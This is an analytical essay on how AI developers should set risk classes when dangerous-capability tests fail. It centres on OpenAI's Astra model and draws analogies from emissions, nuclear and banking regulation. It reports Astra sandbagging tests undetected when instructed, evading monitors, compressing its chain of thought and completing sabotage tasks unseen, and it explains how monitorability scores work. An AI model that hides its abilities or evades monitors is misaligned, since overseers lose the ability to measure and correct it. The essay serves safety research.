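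On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests that showed large advances in cybersecurity and in coding with little human direction. Experts had also assessed the model. OpenAI did not yet know whether Astra met either part of the Critical definition.

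Before it had settled the class, OpenAI tightened security, paused work that fell short of the new requirements, and extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It also began recommending security controls to outside testers who ran risky evaluations. OpenAI explained on 18 August that its rules for models at Sol's level or above required monitoring of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and of evaluations that involved tools. The new requirement for Astra covered every run with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the runs it monitored, though this varied a lot.

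OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical, 25 days after announcing that it couldn't rule this out. Some of the new evidence came from the version of ExploitBench that OpenAI had built with 20 newer flaws. While working on them, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. More evidence came from the experts' tests on a hardened browser and operating system. In the browser, Astra assembled an attack that broke out of the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

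The formal classification changed less in practice than the 7 August announcement had, because much of the extra protection was already in place. OpenAI said the same day that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and the release began on 3 September. The company initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to expand access later. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to bypass its cybersecurity restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol.

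Whether this satisfied the 2025 text depends on what counts as having specified safeguards for Critical. OpenAI could fairly say that it had designed, tested and described them by the time it made the designation. But it had described them in announcements about one model, and an outsider can't check them against a general standard written beforehand. The framework's own test is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version as having stronger requirements for what this phrase means in practice. Stein-Perlman finds the phrase nearly empty, since sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right standard at any level of capability. The framework doesn't settle the difficult question of how much assurance is enough.

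The Astra case counts somewhat against his view that the framework is too weak to constrain OpenAI. The company announced a possible Critical rating before it was sure, and accepted delay and extra computing costs as a result. But the breach of Hugging Face the month before had already given OpenAI strong reasons to tighten security, so it's hard to tell how much of this the framework caused.

### High scores and failed tests

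A developer can be unable to rule out a threshold for two different reasons. The model may have scored high on tests that only approximate the real danger. For example, Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but no one knew whether the plans would work. Alternatively, the test may have failed, so a low score is weak evidence of what the model can do.

All four precautionary classifications came mainly from strong performance. No developer moved a model up because it had scored low on a test that the developer no longer trusted. Astra fits this pattern least well, because OpenAI's older cybersecurity tests had stopped being useful and one newer benchmark was probably contaminated. But Astra's scores on those tests were at or near the top, which suggested danger, and OpenAI followed up with harder tasks. A developer has much less reason to look again when an unreliable test produces a low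 score.

A high score gets more attention because, on a reasonable test, it raises the estimated probability that the model is dangerous. A low score on a useless test leaves that estimate unchanged, so a developer that waits for the estimate to rise will never act in response to a useless test, even if the estimate was already high.

The outcome was different in cases where the measurement did fail. METR couldn't get a robust time horizon for Sol, but losing that test didn't by itself change the model's classification. METR used other evidence to judge the model below Critical for AI self-improvement.

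OpenAI rated Astra High in biology but not Critical, based partly on scores below the thresholds. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when instructed to. The monitors therefore can't provide much assurance that Astra didn't deliberately underperform on the biology tests.

OpenAI had some reasons not to raise the biology rating. Astra evaded the monitors in tests where OpenAI told it to, OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and nobody has shown that it sandbagged on the biology tests. But those reasons concern whether Astra is likely to hide an ability. If it did hide one, OpenAI would need a way to detect that other than the monitors Astra had evaded.

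### Findings with no class to raise

The sandbagging result changed no rating partly because OpenAI's framework has no rating for sandbagging. The 2025 version sets High and Critical thresholds for its Tracked Categories, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its Research Categories, which have no such thresholds, include sandbagging and "undermining safeguards", which covers deceiving overseers, colluding with monitoring models and planting weaknesses in the safeguards' code.

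OpenAI puts a danger on the research list either because it is too poorly understood to measure rigorously or because it causes no severe harm directly but weakens the safeguards against something that does. The second reason makes some sense. A model that sandbags on a biology test hasn't hurt anyone by doing so, and the harm would come from the biological ability it concealed. It would be odd to call the sandbagging Critical in the same sense as the ability to create a new pathogen.

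The framework attaches a "potential response" to each item on the list. For sandbagging, OpenAI would either find a way of testing that overcomes it or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. This is the closest the framework comes to a rule for a failed test, and it's a fairly good one. If OpenAI suspected that a model had held back in a cybersecurity test, for instance, it could replace the low score with the upper bound, which might put the model in the High class.

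The upper bound is hard to produce. OpenAI would need some results in which the model wasn't sandbagging, and it would need to know which ones they were. If it can't detect sandbagging, it has neither. The framework doesn't cover this case, and because the responses are only potential ones, OpenAI hasn't clearly committed to using them.

OpenAI's response to a model that can undermine safeguards has a different gap, because it applies only if the model is already rated High or Critical in a tracked category. OpenAI would then require the argument for its safeguards to hold up even against a model with that ability. But a model that hid dangerous cybersecurity skills in tests would be rated below High in cybersecurity, so finding that it can also deceive monitors would not trigger even this response.

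Stein-Perlman noticed much of this in 2025. He thought the Research Categories were a good addition, but worried that models would undermine safeguards in ways that were hard to notice and that OpenAI had no real plan for this. In his view, the framework's list of methods for showing that a model is safe doesn't properly consider this risk, because some rely on how the model behaves in tests, or even on how earlier models behaved. A model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurred during testing. He also pointed out that OpenAI's promise to publish results mentions only the tracked categories.

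Other dangers are no longer on either list. The first version of the framework had a Critical threshold for persuasion, which OpenAI removed in the 2025 version because it decided that persuasion didn't fit the definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument entirely unpersuasive. His objection shows that OpenAI has to judge which dangers get a class and then which class each one gets. Uncertainty about a test can only affect the second judgement.

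OpenAI did publish findings from the research list for Astra, disclosing that the model was harder to monitor than Sol, better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI promised to investigate further and called for ways of checking a model's alignment that don't depend on reading its reasoning, but it didn't assign a class to these findings. This gap was less serious than it could have been, because Astra was already Critical in cybersecurity and had the strictest protections for that reason. The next model to evade monitors may not have another capability that so clearly calls for those protections.

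A developer can make its inability to rule out a risk part of a threshold, as Google DeepMind's framework does. The framework includes levels for "instrumental reasoning", which roughly means a model's ability to scheme towards a goal. A model reaches the lower level if it understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough to get round basic oversight, that without further mitigations Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. But the developer still has to test for stealth, and a stealthy model might hide that ability too.

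### The framework OpenAI promised

On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. It wanted to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and to involve outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both described this as a rewrite already under way. OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach as recently as May, when it published a separate document on its legal obligations.

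OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by the end of November. On 28 September it was still "working on a framework" for the safety documentation it thinks should precede frontier training runs. On 18 November it described a safety review between each stage of a model's development and use, and stronger demands for evidence of alignment. These measures change how the company works, but they don't include new definitions of High and Critical or a rule for what happens to a model's class when a test fails. SAG's role is also loosely defined, since OpenAI writes only that the group may review these decisions.

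It is also unclear who has been rewriting the framework. The Next Web reported that in July OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team, which owned the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) attributes that claim to the *Financial Times* and adds that OpenAI disputes it, saying the team remains.

On 30 November OpenAI came closer to treating the loss of monitoring as a threshold in its own right. It proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with a first threshold that would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under such a rule, Astra's lower monitorability would have counted directly, whatever its cybersecurity score. But this is a proposal for the whole industry, and the 2025 framework still has no class for a model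 that OpenAI's monitors can't read.

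## Whether missing evidence should raise the class, and by how much

Few policies specify which class a model belongs in after its test has failed, and there is little outside guidance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a field that lacks a stable scientific consensus and whose emerging practices often fit poorly with established risk management. The developer can keep the last class, keep it for a limited time, raise it by one level, assume the worst class, or leave the class unchanged but restrict the model's use.

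### Five defaults

Keeping the last class is the easiest default, and sometimes it is right. A model doesn't become more capable because a test server has crashed, so a sound result from last month still holds for the same model with the same tools. It is less reliable once the developer has retrained the model or given it better scaffolding. Caputo and colleagues add that a released model can need a higher class because the threat has changed, for instance when someone discovers a new way round its refusals. The default is not justified when the developer learns that the test was never valid. If the model recognised this month's test, it may well have recognised last month's too, in which case the last class never had good evidence behind it.

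A time limit stops the developer from keeping the last measured class indefinitely, but it is less clear why there should be any grace period. The higher class adds expense and limits use of the model every day it applies, and going without it adds risk every day, so if it is worth applying for a month, it is usually worth applying from the first day. The main exception is when the safeguards have a large one-off cost and the developer has a good chance of repairing the test within days.

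Raising the class by one level makes sense if the tests for the level above that still work. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a simple mathematical model that helps to show why. They put levels of danger on a single scale and let the sensitivity of the tests, *r*, vary along it. A test can only catch an AI system that has reached the level the test looks for. If the threshold is at *y\** and the system's true level is *y*, the probability that testing reveals the crossing is:

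1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y\** to *y*

If the sensitivity is constant, the integral is *r* times the distance past the threshold. A system barely over the threshold will usually pass, and one far beyond it will usually be detected. The probability of detection rises from 40% to 90% when the system is about 4.5 times as far past the threshold.

If a developer loses its tests for High but its tests for Critical still work, a clean result on the Critical tests is a good reason to raise the class no further than High, because a model well beyond Critical would probably have shown it there. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting investment between tests close to the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, which limits how late a developer can notice that a model has crossed a threshold. But stopping at High assumes that the failure affects only one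 part of the scale. If a model is hiding its abilities, the Critical tests may be no better than the High ones.

When evidence is missing, the developer might assume the worst class. This can be very expensive, since a Critical rating could mean halting development. It would also make no sense for a small model that nobody thinks could be Critical, however badly its tests had gone. It is more sensible to assume the worst class that is plausible for the model. Caputo and colleagues note that developers can forecast a model's abilities fairly well from its computing power, data and architecture, although newer reasoning techniques make the upper limit harder to predict.

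Finally, the developer can keep the class unchanged and restrict use. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends a similar approach for public bodies when uncertainty is high, with "if-then" triggers that automatically bring in stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. Restrictions are quick to apply and easy to lift, and the developer makes no claim about the model that it can't support. However, a risk class usually also brings protections unrelated to customers. Cutting the number of users does little good if somebody steals the model, so a developer that chooses restrictions should still check whether its security would be adequate for the higher class.

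### Comparing the harm averted with the cost

Whether to raise the class depends on how likely the model is to be above the threshold, how much good the extra safeguards would do if it is, and what they cost. The developer should raise the class when:

probability of being above the threshold × harm the safeguards would avert > cost of the safeguards

Raising the class is worthwhile if the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds the break-even probability, which is the cost of raising the class divided by the harm averted. The cost includes computing power, delay and the value of the uses that the safeguards prevent. The harm averted is an average for a model that is above the threshold.

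Suppose, for illustration, that a model above the threshold has a 10% chance of causing $200 billion of damage without the higher safeguards and no chance with them. For such a model, the safeguards avert $20 billion of damage on average. If they cost $1 billion, they break even when there is a 5% probability that the model is above the threshold.

In the earlier example, a clean result from a test with a 90% detection rate left a 2.4% probability that the model was above the threshold. Raising the class would avert about $490 million of expected harm at a cost of $1 billion, so the developer should not raise it. With a detection rate of 40%, the probability was 13%. Raising the class would then avert about $2.6 billion of expected harm, so the developer should raise it. The decision changes because the developer has learned that the test is less sensitive than it thought, even though the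 model and its score are the same.

A clean result keeps the model in the lower class only if the detection rate is at least (*p* − *b*) / (*p*(1 − *b*)), where *p* is the prior probability and *b* is the break-even probability.

| Probability before testing | Break-even 1% | Break-even 5% | Break-even 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | none needed | none needed |
| 10% | 91% | 53% | none needed |
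| 20% | 96% | 79% | 56% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 89% |

In the running example, the decision changes when the detection rate falls below 79%. To claim a rate of at least 79% with 95% confidence, the developer would need to test 13 planted cases and detect them all. If the break-even were 1%, the developer would need to detect all of 73 cases. The developer therefore has to test more planted cases before relying on a clean result when the safeguards could avert more harm for their cost.

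Sandbagging makes this harder. Suppose the test catches 90% of dangerous models that try their best and none of those that hide the ability. The overall detection rate stays above 79% only if fewer than about 12% of dangerous models would hide it. OpenAI's reasons for leaving Astra's biology rating at High would matter here. Evidence that Astra broke restrictions less often than Sol suggests that hiding is less likely, but it doesn't establish that the probability is below 12%, or below whatever figure better estimates would give.

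The calculation is also very sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. If an unprotected model above the threshold had a 1% chance of causing the disaster instead of 10%, the break-even would be 50%, and the developer would not raise the class even with the poor test. If the chance were 50%, the break-even would be 1%, and the developer would raise the class even with the good test. The result depends just as much on the prior, which the developer chooses. With a 5% break-even, a developer that starts from a prior of 4% never has to raise the class, even if its test detects nothing.

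For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk estimates inform decisions about AI models but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable. Crossing a limit might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, who could then have a veto, or to run another set of in-depth tests. Their advice seems right for the exact break-even figure, but the direction of the result is more robust. For any fixed prior and costs, a worse detection rate can only strengthen the case for raising the class.

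A simple comparison of costs and benefits may also be too lenient. Koessler and colleagues describe a common approach in other industries, under which companies must keep reducing risks above a certain level until the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If that meant ten times the benefit, the break-even in the example would fall from 5% to 0.5%, and the developer would have to raise the class after either test. They also favour a larger margin of safety where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. In the Dutch nuclear industry, for example, the acceptable annual probability of an accident falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold.

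### Why the developer should bear the doubt

One argument for raising the class is that the developer should bear the burden of proof. The developer built the model, chose the tests and earns money from the release, while most of the people a disaster would harm have no say. Koessler and colleagues similarly prefer that regulators rather than companies decide how much risk is acceptable, partly because much of the harm would fall on outsiders. They also warn that companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable after the fact.

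A developer can meet this burden without proving that the model lacks an ability, which is impossible because tests give only a lower bound. Under the cost rule, the developer only needs to show that the probability that the model has the ability is below the break-even, which a decent test can do if the prior isn't too high. The burden can also vary with the stakes. Caputo and colleagues want safety buffers to match the measurement error in each area of risk and to widen in higher tiers, with a higher burden of proof for anyone who wants to shrink them. A developer that loses its tests near the Critical threshold should therefore give the model less benefit of the doubt than one that loses them near High.

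The other argument is about incentives. Suppose a developer raises the class only when a test finds the dangerous ability. In the running example, a test with a 90% detection rate moves 18 of the 100 models to the higher class, and a useless test moves none. A developer that knows less about its models can therefore release more of them without extra safeguards, and it probably spends less on testing too.

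The cost rule with a 5% break-even reverses this. A developer with a useless test must move all 100 models up, because each still has a 20% probability of being dangerous. A developer with the good test moves up 18 and keeps 82 in the lower class, so developers have a commercial reason to invest in testing.

Developers want to measure the abilities they sell, but customers mostly pay for coding and writing. A company can measure those very well without ever checking whether its biology test would catch a model that was holding back. This can happen without bad faith. A company that puts off a validation study to meet a release date knows as little as one that avoids the study on purpose. Bova and colleagues identify competition between AI companies as one of the main reasons why testing for dangerous abilities might fail. It can stop companies from building up the resources for good tests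 or from acting on the results.

This is probably the better of the two arguments. People disagree about who owes what to whom, but it's hard to defend a rule that rewards a developer for having a worse test.

### What goes wrong when doubt raises the class

If developers raise the class whenever they are in doubt, most of the models they move up won't be dangerous. If each model has a 13% chance of being above the threshold, an average of 87 in every 100 will be below it. Once enough of these models are classed as High, customers and regulators can't learn much about a model from the label. Staff may also take less care with High models after working on several that turned out to be ordinary.

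Developers could avoid much of this problem by publishing the reason for a class along with the class itself. Anthropic called its level-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 provisional, and a developer could do the same whenever it raises a class because a test has failed. A provisional High model would get the same safeguards as any other High model, but outsiders could tell that nobody had measured a High ability. A provisional class also needs a date for new tests. Without one, a developer that has already paid for the safeguards has little reason to test again, and after a few years the High class could include many models that nobody has tested properly.

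Extra safeguards are also often costly and limit what people can do with AI, as Caputo and colleagues accept. They would like developers to eventually weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, but they think it is too early for that because it is hard to predict how much one system would help to cure cancer, let alone compare this with deaths from a terrorist attack. In cybersecurity, withholding a model can even reduce safety, because defenders could have used it to find and fix flaws.

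The cost rule already counts these losses, though a developer might well estimate them badly. Some safeguards in a class burden users more than others. Better protection against model theft doesn't burden users directly, and Caputo and colleagues suggest that regulators might require it regardless of its cost to the company. A developer in doubt could add that protection immediately and be more selective about cutting off access.

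A failed test can justify raising a model's class even when the failure is no evidence about how dangerous the model is. If a power cut ruins an evaluation, the model is as dangerous as it was the day before, but the developer lacks the clean result that the lower class depended on. That result would have brought the probability down from 20% to 2.4%. Without it, the probability is still 20%, well above the 5% break-even. A developer has no reason to raise the class if the model's prior was already low or there is other good evidence in its favour.

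A test's failure can also be evidence of capability, because strong models are more likely than weak ones to reach the top score, recognise the test or find a way to cheat. Suppose 20% of models are dangerous, and a test breaks down for 30% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Of 100 models, 6 dangerous ones and 8 safe ones would break the test, so a model that broke it would have a 43% chance of being dangerous, about twice the original 20%. The developer needs to find out why the test failed before deciding what the failure means.

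The most serious practical objection is that developers would respond by hiding failures. If admitting that a test doesn't work raises the class, the people running the test have a reason not to check it closely. They could also replace it with an easier one, or validate it on planted cases that any test would catch. Koessler and colleagues raise the same worry about limits on risk, which give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use more, and more diverse, outside assessors. They also suggest splitting a risk into separate steps and asking different people to estimate each one, so that no single assessor can easily steer the final number.

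A better-designed rule can also avoid relying on developers to report their own failed tests. It would let a model stay in the lower class only while the developer has a validated test, and it would count a test without a recent validation as missing. The developer then couldn't avoid a higher class by keeping quiet about a failure, as it could if only reported failures raised the class. It would have to name its tests before training and show that any replacement catches at least the planted cases that the old one caught. A determined company could still fake the validation, but producing false evidence is riskier than failing to mention a problem.

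### A model already in the top class

Missing evidence can't raise the class of a model that is already in the highest one. OpenAI's framework has nothing above Critical, so if the cybersecurity tests for Astra stopped working, its class would stay the same.

The loss would still matter because the top class has no upper limit. A model could barely meet the definition of Critical or far exceed it. In the mathematical model that Bova and colleagues use, the estimate of danger is the highest level that any test has detected. If a developer has no tests above a certain level, the estimate can't exceed that level, and any further gain in ability increases the error by the same amount. Safeguards that are good enough for a weaker Critical model could be inadequate for a stronger one, and the developer would have no test result showing the difference.

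A model already in the top class, Critical, can't be moved any higher, so the developer needs a series of increasingly strict restrictions within that class. It might reduce the number of customers, then the tools the model can use, then how long it can work without a person checking. Under the cost rule, the developer takes each step if the expected harm that step averts is greater than its cost. It's best to write the steps down in advance, since a company whose most valuable model is already Critical has a great deal to lose from each one.

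The final step in escalation may be to not use the model at all. Caputo and colleagues argue that if attackers can remove or bypass safeguards, some extremely capable systems may pose an unacceptable risk whatever safeguards are applied. Developers shouldn't deploy such a system until they have made its safeguards much harder to defeat. Losing the ability to measure the capabilities of a model in the highest risk class brings it closer to this point, because the developer can no longer tell how strong the safeguards need to be.

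### Missing readings in power stations, reactors and banks

Some other industries have rules for missing readings that get stricter as the measurements get worse. The most detailed example here comes from US air pollution law. Large plants measure the sulphur dioxide in their smoke continuously, and every monitor has gaps. eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, requires operators to track how much of the time each monitor supplies valid data. A companion rule, eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, sets the value they must report for each missing hour. In August 2026 the values for sulphur dioxide were as follows.

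| Monitor availability | Shorter outage | Longer outage |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | Over 24 hours: 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
| 90% to below 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | Over 8 hours: 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
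| 80% to below 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the unit could potentially emit | The same |

An imaginary plant loses its sulphur dioxide monitor for 30 hours. The readings just before and after are 100 parts per million. In the last 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile was 140, the 95th percentile was 160 and the highest reading was 200. The most the plant could emit is 500. If the monitor's availability is 96%, the operator reports 140 for each missing hour. At 92% the figure is 160, at 85% it is 200, and at 75% it is 500. The plant's actual emissions could be the same in all four cases. US plants need an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they report, so neglecting a monitor raises the operator's costs.

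The operator may be able to report a lower value if it provides other evidence. If the plant has equipment that removes sulphur dioxide, and the operator can show that it was working during the monitor's outage, the operator may base the reported value on hours when the equipment was running. When the monitor's availability is below 80%, the operator may then report the greater of the highest concentration it would expect with the equipment working and 1.25 times the highest concentration recorded with it working.

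Nuclear operators respond to missing readings by declaring an emergency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Emergency Action Level Development* lists four classes of emergency: Unusual Event, Alert, Site-Area Emergency and General Emergency. An emergency action level is a predetermined, observable condition that puts the plant in one of these classes. Most of the detail comes from NEI 99-01, an industry guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute. Under its 2012 revision, operators who unexpectedly lose important control-room indications for 15 minutes declare an Unusual Event, or an Alert if the reactor is going through a significant transient, such as a sudden large change in power.

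The difference between the two responses fits the cost rule. The operators have lost the same information in both cases, but the prior probability of trouble is higher for a reactor in a transient. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a transient might be a training run in which the model's abilities are rising fast. Losing a test during such a run should count for more than losing it for a model that has been in use, unchanged, for a year.

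Some of the guide's other conditions treat a missing reading the same as a bad one. In one common reactor design, the reactor coolant barrier counts as lost if operators cannot keep the water above the top of the fuel or cannot determine the water level. NEI (2024) kept this wording in the latest revision, which the NRC endorsed in September 2025 (*Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors*, 2025). For the containment, NEI introduced a condition that applies when operators can't determine that debris from a melted core will stay inside the reactor vessel, even if they haven't shown that it will escape.

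The 2024 revision also dealt with false alarms. A radiation monitor in the containment can pick up radiation from nearby pipes even if nothing has leaked. To prevent unwarranted emergency declarations, NEI added a second condition for the reactor coolant barrier, a rise in the water collected in the containment sump. It also rewrote a condition for General Emergencies during shutdown to depend on an extended loss of the ability to cool the core, partly because instruments may be out of service for maintenance then. Both changes address class inflation better than ignoring missing readings would, and AI developers could similarly refine their triggers as they learn which ones go off needlessly.

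Banks face a penalty when their risk estimates prove too low too often. The international Basel rules let a bank use its own model to estimate a daily trading loss that actual losses should exceed only 1% of the time. Backtesting compares these estimates with about 250 days of actual results. A day when the loss exceeds the estimate is called an exception, and an accurate model should produce two or three a year. Up to four exceptions have no effect. From the fifth, the multiplier used to set the bank's capital requirement rises in steps, reaching a third above its starting value at ten or more exceptions.

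The steps are gradual because even an accurate model can have several exceptions by chance. It would have five or more about 11% of the time, but almost never ten. AI developers could use the same idea for planted cases. They might widen the safety buffer a little after one missed case, and after several they might conclude that the test is no longer good enough to keep a model in the lower class. This would be one way to match the buffer to the measurement error, as Caputo and colleagues recommend.

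### What AI developers can borrow

The emissions rules offer the most to copy. They take into account the monitor's record as well as the current gap, so an operator can't treat every outage as an isolated accident. They allow leniency for short gaps in a good record, when the hours on either side are a fair guide. An operator may not use data more than three years old, and a plant that burns several fuels may keep a separate record for each. If it burns two at once and has no separate record for the mixture, the operator has to use the data for the dirtier fuel. Similarly, an AI developer that loses a biology test has no reason to raise the cybersecurity class. But if the failure could affect both areas, as sandbagging could, the developer should assume that it does.

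Two parts of the emissions rules are much harder to apply to AI models. The first is the use of percentiles. A power station records thousands of readings a year, and the procedures normally start only after the monitor has 720 hours of valid data. A new AI model may go through a given dangerous-capability test only a handful of times before release, which is too few for percentiles to mean much. The second is the use of a physical maximum. An engineer can calculate the highest possible concentration from the sulphur content of the fuel, but nobody can yet calculate the most that an AI model could do. A developer that wants to substitute the worst possible value therefore has to estimate it from similar models or from forecasts.

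The most important difference between a sulphur monitor and a capability evaluation is that a model may deliberately underperform when it recognises a test. A monitor may fail because of dirt or poor maintenance, but it doesn't act strategically, so an operator can use the readings before and after a gap to fill it. If a model is sandbagging, the results on either side of a gap may be as misleading as the missing one would have been. Substituting the 90th percentile of past scores, or even the highest, won't help much if the model underperformed every time. The developer has to base the substitute on something the model can't influence, such as the abilities of comparable models.

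Strategic behaviour also changes which safeguards against false alarms make sense. In a reactor, it is reasonable to require both high radiation and a rising sump level before raising an alarm, because nothing is deliberately suppressing either reading. Suppose an AI developer has two independent signs that a model is hiding an ability, each of which appears in 60% of real cases. Acting only when both appear would catch 36% of those cases, and the model could prevent any response by suppressing either sign. Acting on either sign would catch 84% but cause more false alarms, which the developer should usually accept when it suspects concealment.

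## When the model itself weakens the monitoring

A developer may find that a model writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did, with no sign that it is trying to conceal anything. It may find that the model can hide its behaviour when testers tell it to, or that it does so in real use without being asked. Each finding justifies a different response, so calling them all evasion would be misleading. OpenAI documented the first two when it released GPT-6 Astra, and an incident a month later looked a good deal like the third.

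### How monitorability is scored

Evaluators score monitorability by giving a model a task, asking a second model, the monitor, a question about what the first one did, and comparing the monitor's answer with the truth. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) describes a suite of such tests, which OpenAI used for Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. In some tests, evaluators plant a hint and ask the monitor whether it influenced the model's answer. In others, they ask which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether its output has a certain property, such as containing code that cheats.

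The monitor's true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of real cases that it reports. Its true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it clears. The main score, g-mean², is the product of the two rates. (Their geometric mean is the square root of that product.) *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracks this score while models train and takes the same definition from Guan and colleagues.

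Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. If the monitor catches 80 of the cheating runs and clears 90 of the honest ones, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest runs, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. A monitor that never flags anything also scores 0, and one that flags runs by coin toss scores about 0.25.

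The score treats the two kinds of error alike, which is a drawback for safety. A monitor that caught 90 cheating runs and cleared 80 honest ones would also score 0.72, though it would miss half as many cheating runs. A false alarm rate of 10% would also be unworkable in daily use, because it would produce more than 5,000 false alarms over the 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI replayed with Astra. OpenAI's actual monitor raised 34 serious flags. The score is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure what share of misbehaviour a developer would catch in practice.

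In tests with a planted hint, evaluators also drop any question where the hint never changed the model's answer, because the monitor has nothing to detect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the score to a model from outside OpenAI, explains that evaluators choose the questions with one batch of responses and calculate the score with another. Using the same batch for both would favour questions where the hint only seemed to matter by chance.

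*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores monitorability differently, using a measure based on how often the monitor attributes a successful answer to the planted change when that change was present. A monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score. A developer that promises to keep monitorability above some level therefore has to specify which measure it is using.

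### When the model reveals less

OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. The two monitors that saw the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The monitor that saw only actions scored higher on Astra.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Most of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of the same length. It remained in two tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions in which a patient's opinion could sway the answer. In those tests, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave a reason that looked unrelated to it. In a coding test, Astra described its workarounds in slightly milder terms than Sol did. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate.

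Astra's better score for actions only partly reflects a real improvement. In two tests, its final answers did acknowledge the planted hint more often. In another, both models leaked the same confidential figures when told to, and Astra scored better because it concealed the leak less well. Two other differences came mostly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions still did worse on Astra overall, so the gain on actions didn't make up for the loss on reasoning.

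AISI found that without any written reasoning, Astra could solve half the competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. AISI warns that the 31-minute figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. It also found Astra's reasoning more compressed and a little harder to understand. Outsiders received summaries instead of the raw reasoning, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity runs.

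None of this is a reason to raise Astra's class, because writing less doesn't make a model better at breaking into computers. But monitoring is one of the safeguards the class requires, so if the detection rate falls below the level the developer relied on, the developer has to make up the difference.

Wider coverage can offset a decline in the share of misbehaviour that monitoring catches. If monitoring covers half of all runs and catches 90% of the misbehaviour in them, it catches 45% overall. Covering every run would catch more, even if the detection rate fell to 70%. OpenAI's decision to monitor all of Astra's work with tools could therefore have more than offset the decline. OpenAI can only do this once, though, because coverage can't go above 100%.

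Earlier capability scores can stand after this kind of finding, since nothing suggests that the model deliberately underperformed. The developer should be more careful with behavioural results based on reading the model's reasoning, because a lower count of suspicious thoughts may just mean that the model wrote fewer thoughts down.

Use of the model can also continue, perhaps with a minimum amount of written reasoning for sensitive work. Inc. Russia cites an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to reach the same result. A developer can therefore regain some of the lost monitorability by using more computing power, and should explain why if it chooses not to.

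### When the model can hide its behaviour on instruction

Before testing whether a model can mislead a monitor, evaluators can test whether it has any control over its reasoning. They pair an ordinary question with an instruction about how to write the chain of thought, such as using only lower-case letters. A low score is reassuring, since a model that can't follow a harmless rule about its reasoning probably can't shape that reasoning to deceive anyone.

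Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared reasoning chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, followed it in 23.2%. AISI found a similar rise in its own test, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra.

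A model's ability to control its chain of thought is only an early warning that monitoring may weaken. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares this control with monitorability across 12 models and finds that the relationship between them depends on which instruction and which monitoring test the evaluators use. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at getting past monitors. Direct tests of whether a model can hide its reasoning from monitors should therefore carry more weight than measures of control.

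In those tests, Astra sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected when OpenAI told it to, but almost never against a sensitive monitor that had access to both its reasoning and its actions.

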